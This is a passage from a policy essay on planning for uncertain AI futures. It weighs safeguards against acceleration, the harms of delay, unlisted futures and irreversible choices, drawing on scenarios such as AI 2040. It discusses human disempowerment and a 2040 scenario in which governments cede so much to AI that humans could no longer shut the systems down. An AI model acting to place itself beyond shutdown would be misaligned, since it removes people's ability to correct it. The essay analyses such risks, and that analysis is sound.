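A policy that prepares for several futures usually gives up some benefit in the most likely one. In the example, safeguards reduce the value of the outcome by two points if AI would have brought large benefits anyway. With the hopeful probabilities, choosing safeguards over acceleration lowers the expected value by about 1.2 points, which is a large loss to accept for protection against a 7% danger.

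Delaying AI can harm people. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that AI might reduce. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and concludes that a delay of decades could be worthwhile, but not one of centuries.

Some measures avoid most of this cost because they are useful anyway. Early detection of new viruses would help against natural pandemics even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon. Doing these first makes sense, but they may not be enough, and a government that took only these measures would be assuming that the expensive precautions were unnecessary.

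A compromise can also be worse than any of the policies it combines. AI 2040 warns that politicians who adopted Plan B might sabotage China's projects but never use the extra time for safety. They would then risk war without getting the slowdown that was supposed to justify it. Barak warns against swinging between bans and rapid deployment, which could leave useful medical AI held up by regulations while armies rushed to deploy autonomous weapons.

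### Futures that nobody listed

A policy can be robust only against the futures that someone has tested it on. The payoff table has no separate column for a world where a small group of people controls everything but most people are rich and healthy. That world falls under "benefits only", since humans still steer it, and acceleration scores 10 there. Barak would not accept that score, since the essay says such a future would be bad even if people were well off. Splitting the column in two might change the recommended policy.

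Detailed planning does not remove this problem. A reader of the *AI 2040* launch post objected that the plan never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although voters might like the idea. The story of Plan B does have the president merge the main American projects into one, but a takeover driven by voters' anger at AI companies would be a different future from one driven by rivalry with China, and might need a different response.

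Planners can add new futures as people suggest them. This helps, and adding a future never reduces a policy's largest regret, so a longer list cannot make a policy look safer. Planners can also keep money, staff and authority in reserve for events that no one foresaw. But a reserve is easy to cut in a quiet year, because its defenders cannot name the events it is meant for.

### Choices that cannot be reversed

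Adaptive plans assume that a government can change course. If it cannot, a warning may be useless, which affects how much the government should spend beforehand. Climate economists have studied a similar problem. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews models in which warming can push part of the climate past a tipping point, after which it will not recover. In these models, the risk of passing that point makes the price on each tonne of carbon much higher, because cutting emissions might prevent the change. The price falls sharply once the change has happened, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. In one study with five tipping points that could affect one another, the risk raised the starting price nearly eightfold.

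The lesson also applies to human disempowerment, because precautions against a permanent loss are most valuable before anyone knows whether they were needed. But climate scientists can at least estimate how warming affects an ice sheet, and nobody has comparable measurements for AI, so the eightfold figure does not apply to disempowerment.

Caution can preserve options, but it can also remove them. Publishing a powerful model is irreversible because people will keep copies, whereas a government can release a secret model later. But if restricted access gives a few officials or companies control over everyone else, they may never end it. People who die during a delay also cannot benefit from a later cure.

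Plan A faces this problem twice. To stay reversible, it relies on large data centres, which governments can switch off, instead of better algorithms, which nobody can recall once they spread. But its open research would spread any algorithms people did discover. And in 2040, the story's governments hand over so much to AI systems that humans could no longer shut them all down. The plan allows more than a decade to prepare for that decision, but no signpost could help if it turned out to be a mistake.
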